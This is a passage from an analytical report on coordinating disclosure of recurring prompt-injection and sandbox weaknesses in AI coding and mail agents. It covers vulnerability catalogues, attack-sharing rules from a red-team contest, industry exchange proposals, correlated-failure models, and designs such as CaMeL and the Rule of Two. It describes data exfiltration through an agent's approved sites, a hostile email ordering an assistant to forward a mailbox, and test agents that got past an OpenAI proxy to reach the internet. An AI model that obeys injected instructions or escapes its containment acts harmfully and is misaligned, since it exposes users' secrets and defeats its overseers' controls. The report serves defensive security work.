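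This is a poor reason to leave users uninformed. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability doesn't require that a complete fix exist, so the flaw in Anthropic's review tool seems to qualify. Users could have learned from a public record that they should update and run the tool only on pull requests they trust. As The Next Web argues, someone who steals a GitHub token can do the same damage however they got it.

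Clearer rules may come from a draft playbook, described in minutes of a CVE Board meeting, on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. Prompt injection is one of its main subjects. The working group behind it stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. This view should favour assigning numbers to flaws like those in the coding agents, which involved permissions and credentials as well as a model that followed instructions from the wrong person.

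A CVE number can also give false reassurance. A scanner that finds Claude Code 2.1.163 will correctly report that CVE-2026-54316 is fixed, but that fix closes only one route for getting data out. The scanner can't detect whether the agent can still read secrets or whether another approved site offers a similar route.

### What CWE, OWASP and ATLAS add

CVE records are tied to products, and here CWE doesn't connect similar mistakes across those products, although in principle it should. The Claude Code record lists three types of weakness: an overly permissive list of allowed inputs, exposure of sensitive information, and a covert storage channel. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) lists only improper input validation, a very broad type. Snyk files the same Gemini flaw under two kinds of command injection.

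Meged considers the Claude Code and Gemini CLI flaws to be the same mistake, yet their official records share no CWE type. Neither record uses CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, and that omission is defensible given MITRE's warning about indirect injection. The catalogue would be more useful for comparing agents if the organisations that assign numbers agreed on how to label common patterns.

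OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list ranks risks such as hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, abusing its identity and privileges, and poisoning its memory. A team can use it while designing a product, before anyone has found a flaw, but its categories are too broad for reporting a flaw to another maker. For example, "Identity and privilege abuse" covers both a mail assistant with unnecessary permission to send email and a coding agent that can read another process's keys.

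MITRE ATLAS catalogues the steps attackers take against AI systems and includes case studies. An entry might cover injecting instructions through a document, or sending stolen data out through one of the agent's own tools. The catalogue is particularly useful for monitoring, because a security team that looks for secrets leaving through a permitted tool may catch the theft without knowing which design mistake made it possible.

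Each catalogue therefore describes a different aspect of the same attack on Claude Code. CVE identifies the versions to replace, CWE the faulty list of sites, OWASP the general risk, and ATLAS the attacker's method. A competitor's engineers could learn from all four, but someone would still have to write a harmless test for them to run.

### How the 2026 contest shared its attacks

Tests for weaknesses in models have to contain real attacks, so it matters who receives them. Gray Swan's second contest, for example, collected successful attacks on models from rival companies, and Dziemian and colleagues gave different recipients different parts of the data.

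| Recipient | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Partner laboratories | All the attack data on their own models and on open-weight models |
| AISI and CAISI | The full data from the contest |
| The public | The test environment, plus 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model |
| Anyone who asks | An evaluation on the full benchmark |

These rules let a laboratory study its own failures without giving competitors working attacks on its product. The two government institutes can compare attacks across all the models, which no single laboratory can do. CAISI used this access to help with the analysis and published its own account of the results, without the attack texts.

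The main drawback is that the most useful attack for one laboratory may be an attack on another laboratory's model, as the reruns of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Under a strict reading of the rules, Anthropic and the institutes received those attacks but the other laboratories did not, unless Gray Swan also shared the results of its reruns. The offered evaluation helps a little because a laboratory can learn how often its model fails, but it may not learn which wording to train against. A coordinator could fix this by rerunning each attack on all the models and sending it to every laboratory whose model is vulnerable to it.

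The promise of complete data also covers only laboratories that took part as partners. The public attacks pose little danger to closed models, but people who use Qwen are exposed to them, and the maker of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

Extending this arrangement to finished agents would be harder. A coordinator would have to adapt each test to each product, because the agents' tools and settings differ, and would need the makers' permission to run it.

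### Agreements and proposals for sharing

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are members, so a warning could quickly reach the makers of several prominent agents. The agreement doesn't cover the makers of most open-source agents. Members share the information in confidence. This may make them more candid, but outsiders can't count the reports or see whether they led to fixes.

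The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking and other industries already have such centres, which pass warnings among their members. The new centre would serve operators of critical infrastructure, who mostly deploy agents that others have built. These operators could act on advice about permissions and credentials, but would depend on the makers to repair a harness. The plan did not specify what members would report or how quickly, and the proposal alone is not evidence that sharing works.

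*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, programmes at each developer for receiving the reports, and legal protection for outside researchers who follow the rules. It also proposes a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone it may concern, because a flaw found in one developer's model may exist in others. This is the closest match to what someone who finds a recurring weakness needs, since that person currently has to work out which companies to contact and negotiate with each one. The paper argues for this design but reports no results from a working centre.

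After the test-environment incidents of summer 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a more detailed proposal on 4 August, a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would look for recurring control failures and could then publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that participants would have to keep detailed records of what went wrong.

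Cybersecurity Dive reports that, under the proposal, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. The 30-day deadline is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", an exception broad enough to cover most reports that a company would rather not publish.

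Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance in August, although their models were behind the incidents that had drawn attention to the problem. Techzine later reported that the alliance was moving to the Linux Foundation and that Nvidia was stepping back so that no single vendor would steer it. The alliance had not yet produced SAFE but still expected to.

A report's contents will matter as much as its recipients. Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani, co-founders of the AI insurance company AIUC, argue in SC Media that investigators need to be able to replay an incident, using a record of what the agent read and did, whether a warning appeared, and how people responded. An attacker can change or delete the web page that contained an injection, so the company has to save a copy. Eykholt and colleagues found in their penetration tests that logs did not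 always record an agent's actions, so some companies would have little to share.

### Objections to sharing

Publishing a recurring weakness can help attackers more than publishing a flaw in a single product, because the makers finish their repairs at different times. Starlette's maintainer could release a fix a day before the flaw became public, but when six companies each need their own fix, no single date suits them all. Waiting for the slowest company keeps users of the other five uninformed for longer, while publishing after the first repair shows attackers what to try on the remaining products. Wiz faced this choice with a symbolic link weakness and published while two of the six makers had yet to announce a fix.

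Researchers can reduce this risk by releasing information in stages. They can give the makers the details and a test first, then give the public a general description later. Working attacks may stay private, as most of the contest's did. Lee and colleagues similarly withheld the names of the eight coding agents they had broken. Secrecy is also risky, because attackers look for these weaknesses too, as someone apparently did with the documentation bot.

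Both the Linux Foundation and AIUC's founders cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Pilots and others report hazards to it in confidence, and the whole industry can learn from the reports. The comparison supports confidential reporting, but a description of a weakness in agents can help an attacker, whereas telling pilots about a badly marked runway does not make it more dangerous. A system for agents therefore needs stricter control over who sees the details, which will slow how quickly others learn from the reports.

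Lawyers have good reasons to advise vendors against reporting a weakness, because a detailed report can become evidence in a lawsuit and a competitor could use it in a sales pitch. AIUC's founders suggest anonymous reports to avoid this. That should work for a common type of deployment, such as a customer-service agent at an unnamed retailer. It will work less well for makers of coding agents, because there are few of them and their products differ in recognisable ways. Anyone who knew the market could probably identify Claude Code from a description of its list of approved sites. A coordinator could remove such details and describe only the general weakness, but some recipients might then fail to recognise it in their own product.

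Competitors sometimes help each other by reporting weaknesses in each other's products. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the rival Copilot, found that Claude Code's GitHub action could expose secrets and reported this to Anthropic. Companies have less reason to publicise weaknesses in their own products, especially when nobody outside has noticed them.

These unnoticed failures may be the most valuable ones to share. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other organisations with similar agents need to know. Krell also argues that such failures have no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. That is true of a model's tendency to exceed its instructions, but less true of the surrounding system. OpenAI's agents reached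 the internet through flaws in a proxy, and software flaws like these can be patched and given identifiers.

OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to define a near miss. If OpenAI had reported the June alert about its proxy within four business days, as SAFE proposes for incidents, the report would have reached the exchange before the attack on Hugging Face. But the staff on call let the test continue, so they might not have thought there was anything to report. The warning would also have helped Hugging Face only if it had been specific enough to act on, and nobody knew then that Hugging Face would be the target.

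The organisations that receive vulnerability reports are also short of capacity. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants describe a sharp rise in their workload. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* starts from the concern that AI companies may find vulnerabilities faster than existing processes can handle them. At first, a new exchange is more likely to add reports than to replace dozens about individual products with one about a recurring weakness, because every maker that runs the test and finds the weakness has a new vulnerability to report.

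Some of this work can be automated or reorganised. The US government has set up a vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said the government's promises for it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, want structural changes to the CVE system. For recurring weaknesses in agents, requiring a harmless test with each report would be a sensible filter, because it would make vague reports harder to submit and good ones easier to check.

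A test would also address much of the complaint that general lessons are too vague to use. "Apply least privilege" is good advice that every engineer has already heard, but a test can show definitively whether an agent's file reader can reach a marker in another process. Some lessons can't take this form, because no single test can establish whether a company's users read approval requests carefully or whether its model will resist a new injection.

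### Evidence that sharing prevents harm

The clearest benefit came in the case of LiteLLM, a shared component. When PyPI quarantined its hostile versions, that one action protected every later user, including those who had never heard of the problem. The Starlette disclosure had a more mixed result because it depended on companies to update, and some were slow.

For weaknesses in separate products, the evidence is less direct. Anthropic closed the route within a week of Microsoft's report, which removed a real opportunity for theft, but nobody can tell whether an attacker would have used it. Oligo's ShadowMQ research shows that finding a pattern in one product can lead to fixes in others. But some of that code was copied, and Oligo did the searching itself, so the research is weaker evidence that a written warning would have led the makers to search their own code.

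Guan's disclosure comes closer to testing that, because Microsoft reported later in April that Claude Code's GitHub action had much the same flaw as Copilot. The timing suggests that Guan's account helped Microsoft find the flaw, but Microsoft may have found it independently.

The contest can't settle the question either, because developers released more robust models afterwards but also changed their training in many other ways. To measure the effect of sharing, Gray Swan could give a laboratory a random half of the attacks that work on its model, withhold the rest, and see whether the next model better resists the types of attack that appeared only in the shared half. For harness weaknesses, a coordinator could record how many recipients ran the supplied test, how many found the weakness and how quickly they fixed it. An exchange such as SAFE could publish these figures without naming companies.

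## Shared security components or separate ones

Even if every maker is warned about a recurring weakness, each must still write its own fix. They could instead all use one well-tested component, such as a sandbox that specialists maintain, and avoid a mistake that each might make separately. But a defect in that component would affect all of them, as the defect in Starlette did. Sharing is easier to justify if separate teams tend to make the same mistakes anyway, so the choice depends partly on how independent separately built software is.

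### The case for common components

Few people who build agents are security specialists. Providers of ordinary cloud services specify which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's, but Eykholt and colleagues observe that agent developers often leave security to the model, through vaguely worded prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. They doubt that more advice to build securely will change this, so they want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes. A good sandbox has to limit the agent's rights, files and network connections and clear out old data, and a mistake in any one of these may leave an attacker a way out.

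The Frontier Model Forum makes a narrower case for sharing. It describes practices that many developers could adopt, but doesn't propose a single component for them all. Some developers, for example, offer a directory of tools they have vetted and still let users add others. The Forum warns that a common protocol doesn't by itself make a product secure, because the protocol's controls depend on "implementation discipline". It also wants standard benchmarks and testing methods, which many agent security problems still lack.

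Agents need some shared standards to work at all. A website has to determine whose agent sent a request and what that agent may do, so agents and websites need a common way to express this. According to the Forum, existing login standards assume a predictable program acting under one identity. An agent is less predictable, and it may act for a user while also having its own identity.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers this kind of sharing. It includes voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols, research on agent identity, and security evaluations that buyers can use to compare products. The motive is partly commercial because, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, developers could otherwise face a fragmented market and slow adoption. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,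 2026) followed in October with principles for the identity work.

A shared sandbox could reduce the average number of firms with a serious flaw but make it more likely that all of them have one at once. As an invented example, suppose ten firms each build their own sandbox, and each sandbox has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. On average, two firms will have a flawed sandbox, and if the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten will is about one in ten million. If the firms instead share one sandbox that experts have tested until the chance of a serious flaw is only 5%, the average falls to 0.5, but the chance that all ten firms have a flaw at once rises to 5%.

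The better choice depends on how much worse it is for ten firms to fail together than at different times. With these numbers, the two options are equally good if a simultaneous failure does four times as much damage as ten separate ones. That is possible if the firms have no unaffected product to switch to, or if they all need the same few experts to help them recover. The 5% could also change, because attackers would search harder for a flaw that let them into all ten firms, although the firms could pool their money to find it first.

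### The monoculture argument

Farmers who plant a single crop can lose everything to one disease. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the same reasoning to Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate then made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread rapidly because infecting each new computer took little guesswork. Geer and colleagues call this "cascade failure". Spare computers with the same vulnerabilities don't protect against it, so the defence requires different kinds of system.

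They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces, so that other companies could make compatible replacements for its products.

The report overstates what the cap could achieve. Geer and colleagues write that it would remove the monoculture risk, but a worm that disabled half of a country's hospital computers would still be a disaster. Slow updating also helped the worms they describe to spread. Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used. The report's publisher was a trade association that had spoken out against Microsoft during its antitrust case, though it describes the authors' conclusions as independent.

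Agents differ from those computers because a sandbox flaw doesn't spread by itself. An attacker normally has to get hostile text to each agent first. But agents increasingly exchange messages, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an injection can pass from one agent to another. If those agents also shared a sandbox flaw, one message could compromise many of them in turn.

Geer and colleagues objected as much to the way Microsoft tied its products together as to its market share. Parts that depend closely on each other are hard to inspect and replace. A small sandbox with a published interface avoids much of this problem, because a company that learns of a flaw can switch to another sandbox. The objection is therefore stronger against a complete agent platform that holds a company's tools, credentials and stored data.

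Copies of a shared product can also differ. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft added code scrambling to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. An attack that relies on the exact arrangement of code in one copy may then fail on another. Scrambling wouldn't help with many agent flaws, since a sandbox that wrongly allows access to a file will allow it however the developer rearranges the code.

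### Whether separate teams fail separately

There is good reason to doubt that separate teams fail independently, so building components separately may protect less against simultaneous failure than independence would imply. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students each wrote their own version of the same program. Six of the programs passed all million tests, but three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict fewer than one input on which three or more failed.

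When Knight and Leveson first examined the mistakes that programs had in common, every one of them appeared at both universities, so the students' universities don't explain the overlap. About half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs. One possible reason they suggest is that compilers and tests catch unusual mistakes more easily, leaving a disproportionate share of common ones in finished programs. If that is true of agents, careful testing will make each product safer but leave the remaining flaws more alike.

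Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model of how programs can fail together even when nobody copies anything. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let t(x) be the chance that a separately written version fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both fail on that input is t(x) × t(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

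P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much t differs between inputs. The term (E[t])² is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions fail together more often than that.

Suppose t is 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and zero on the rest. Each version then fails on 5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. In the model they fail together on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, which is ten times as many. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of t across inputs.

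Adding versions does not always help. In this example, a system that runs three versions and goes with the majority fails on half of the difficult inputs, so it fails 5% of the time, exactly as often as a single version. Eckhardt and Lee derived a condition for when several versions are better than one. A vote among three helps on inputs where t, the share of teams whose versions fail, is below 0.5, and makes the result worse where t is above 0.5.

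Knight and Leveson's data are more encouraging than this example. Their counts imply that a program chosen at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and that two chosen at random failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore removed most of the risk, even though independent programs would have failed together on only about 0.4 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not apply to other programs, and theirs were at most about 1,000 lines long.

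Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their results differ too much. An agent's harness could similarly pass each risky action to two separately built checks and block the action if either check flags it. A harmful action would get through only if both checks missed it. However, there would be more false alarms, because a mistaken flag from either check would stop the agent.

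In security, unlike flight control, an attacker chooses the inputs. The model weights each input by how often it occurs in use, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that this frequency can vary between environments. An attacker can use only the hardest inputs. In the example with t = 0.5, an attacker who used only the difficult tenth would defeat one version half the time and both of two versions a quarter of the time. Averages from random tests therefore overstate how much separate building protects against an attacker.

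### Correlated errors in language models

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce separate versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost was a major obstacle to this approach, and people have begun to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. The programs that Ron and colleagues generated with coding agents still failed together almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

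Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave and found that the models' own errors are correlated too. They measured how similar two models' mistakes were when both were wrong, but not how often both were wrong, so their measure differs slightly from the quantity in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

When one model checks another, errors they share can go unnoticed. Suppose a system compares two models' answers and raises an alarm if they disagree. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, it would miss about 60% of the cases where both models are wrong, instead of the third expected by chance. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may not solve the problem. These results come from quiz questions, which are a weak guide to attacks. Still, a company that uses a second model to review an agent's actions should test the two together,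 because multiplying their separate failure rates could give far too low an estimate of how often both fail.

Correlation also changes the comparison between the ten firms. Suppose there is a 20% chance that building a sandbox involves a trap, such as an obscure feature of the operating system that most teams overlook. Each firm has an 80% chance of a serious flaw if there is a trap and a 5% chance if there isn't. Each firm's overall chance of a serious flaw is still 20%. All the numbers in the table are invented.

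| | Ten separate sandboxes, independent flaws | Ten separate sandboxes, possible common trap | One shared sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular firm has a flaw | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Average number of firms with a flaw | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one firm has a flaw | 89% | 52% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten have a flaw | About 1 in 10 million | 2.1% | 5% |

With the possible trap, building sandboxes separately reduces the chance of a universal failure by only a little more than half, and on average four times as many firms have a flaw as with a shared sandbox. A simultaneous failure would now have to do about six times as much damage as ten separate ones for separate sandboxes to be the better choice.

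Building components separately still has an advantage that the table leaves out. If ten firms make the same mistake in their own sandboxes, an attacker may need a different attack for each, as the cosine mistake in Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. One attack on a shared sandbox would probably work on every firm that used it in a similar way, but one team could also repair it for all ten.

### Common requirements with separate implementations

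A standard can describe what a defence must achieve and leave each maker to write the code. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) takes this approach, with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test very capable agents, which the three US agencies call "super intelligence" agents. It advises these organisations to give each agent only the access its task needs, restrict its network connections to a strict list where possible, and send those connections through a monitored gateway. The agencies expect the details to keep changing as new techniques appear. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

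The guidance only partly covers prompt injection. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker instructed, so a mailbox assistant that obeyed a hostile email would not count. Limits on access would help whether or not an attacker instructed the action.

A maker can meet the wording of a requirement and still have an unsafe system, so a requirement is much more useful when it comes with a test that the system can fail. The proxy in OpenAI's test environment resembled the gateway that the agencies recommend, yet agents got past it before and after OpenAI rebuilt it. The agencies also advise organisations to assume that agents will often find flaws, to test controls before using them, and to verify containment before restarting after an incident.

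Teams that work from the same requirements can also make the same mistakes. If a standard for file access doesn't mention symbolic links, many teams may forget them. Knight and Leveson considered whether their own specification had caused the common mistakes and thought it unlikely, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. A new standard for agents has had no such test, so whoever writes it should try it on several products before asking everyone to adopt it.

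A shared test has a similar problem, since every product that passes may still have the weaknesses the test misses. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 random tests before accepting it, so that a single set wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Organisations that test agents could likewise vary the cases and keep some private. For prompt injection, they would also need attackers who adapt to each product, because published defences that stopped fixed attacks often failed against adaptive ones.

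Standards take time to write, and agents are changing quickly. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. It is meant to give later standards common terms, which would help with the inconsistent labels in the vulnerability catalogues. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that OWASP has formed a research council to turn findings about agents into usable defences faster than traditional standards cycles allow.

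The main drawback of this middle course is that every maker still needs people who can build a good sandbox. A large developer can afford to hire them, but a small open-source project often can't, and is probably safer with a shared component than a homemade one. The industry could reduce the risk of relying on a shared component by maintaining two sandboxes, built by separate teams to the same interface and tested against the same requirements.

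In the invented example, five firms would use each sandbox. If each sandbox had a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the average number of affected firms would still be 0.5. The chance that all ten were affected would fall from 5% to 0.25% if the flaws were independent, and by less if they were correlated. Geer and colleagues proposed the same even split for operating systems. A firm could also move to the other sandbox during repairs to its own. The benefit would be smaller if dividing experts between two projects made both sandboxes worse.

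### CaMeL and the Rule of Two

Even a perfect sandbox allows the actions a task requires, so a hijacked agent can misuse them. Some designs limit what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text, whether or not the model recognises an attack.

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and forward it to the accounts department. CaMeL turns the request into a short program that searches for the supplier's messages, takes the newest invoice and sends it to accounts. If an email contains an order to send the whole mailbox to a stranger, the interpreter that runs the program treats the order as data, and no step in the program carries it out.

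Sometimes a task needs an address that appears in an email. The interpreter records that the address came from outside, so a rule can stop the program from sending anything private there. The Frontier Model Forum describes this protection as deterministic because the interpreter applies the rules as the program runs, whereas a detector can miss an attack.

CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps in advance. It works less well for a request like "deal with anything urgent in my inbox", because the right action depends on what the messages say. Someone also has to write rules that block harmful uses of outside data without blocking ordinary ones. And the interpreter can't verify that data is true, so the assistant would still forward a forged invoice if it appeared to come from the supplier.

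Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is simpler to apply because an agent has to give up only one of the three risky elements. The Forum suggests ways to limit each element for a mail assistant, but every limit takes away something users may want.

| Element | Restriction | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Read messages only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers and other strangers |
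| Private data | See only part of the mailbox | Answers that depend on older or unrelated messages |
| Outside communication | Send only to approved recipients | Automatic replies to new correspondents |

These restrictions reduce the danger but may not fully satisfy the rule. A trusted sender can forward a hostile message without noticing, and even part of a mailbox can contain secrets. The rule also has to cover the whole workflow, as the attack on OpenAI's issue-labelling system showed. An agent that saves notes needs similar care, because text it read in one session could reappear in a later one that has access to private data.

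Developers could reduce the drawbacks by changing permissions during a task. The Forum describes "adaptive least privilege", in which an agent gets a permission only when a task needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. It points out that this works poorly for recurring tasks. An assistant that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day would need the same permissions each time, and a user who had to keep granting them might soon stop reading the requests.

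Companies can implement either design separately, but CaMeL's interpreter is complicated enough that many teams would make mistakes writing one. It is therefore a good candidate for a shared component, with the same risk that one defect would affect everyone who used it. The Rule of Two needs much less new code, and a company can often follow it by withholding a tool or a credential.

These designs also protect in a different way from the model's own resistance. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, suppose a model fails on half the attacks in one tenth of all attacks, and a separate control fails on half of those in another tenth. If the two tenths don't overlap, no attack gets past both defences. If both defences had the same difficult tenth, they would fail together on 2.5% of attacks. Real defences will partly overlap, but wording that gets past a model is not especially likely to get past an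 interpreter that never treats it as an instruction. A company that can afford only one more defence will usually gain more from such a control than from a second model that processes the same text.
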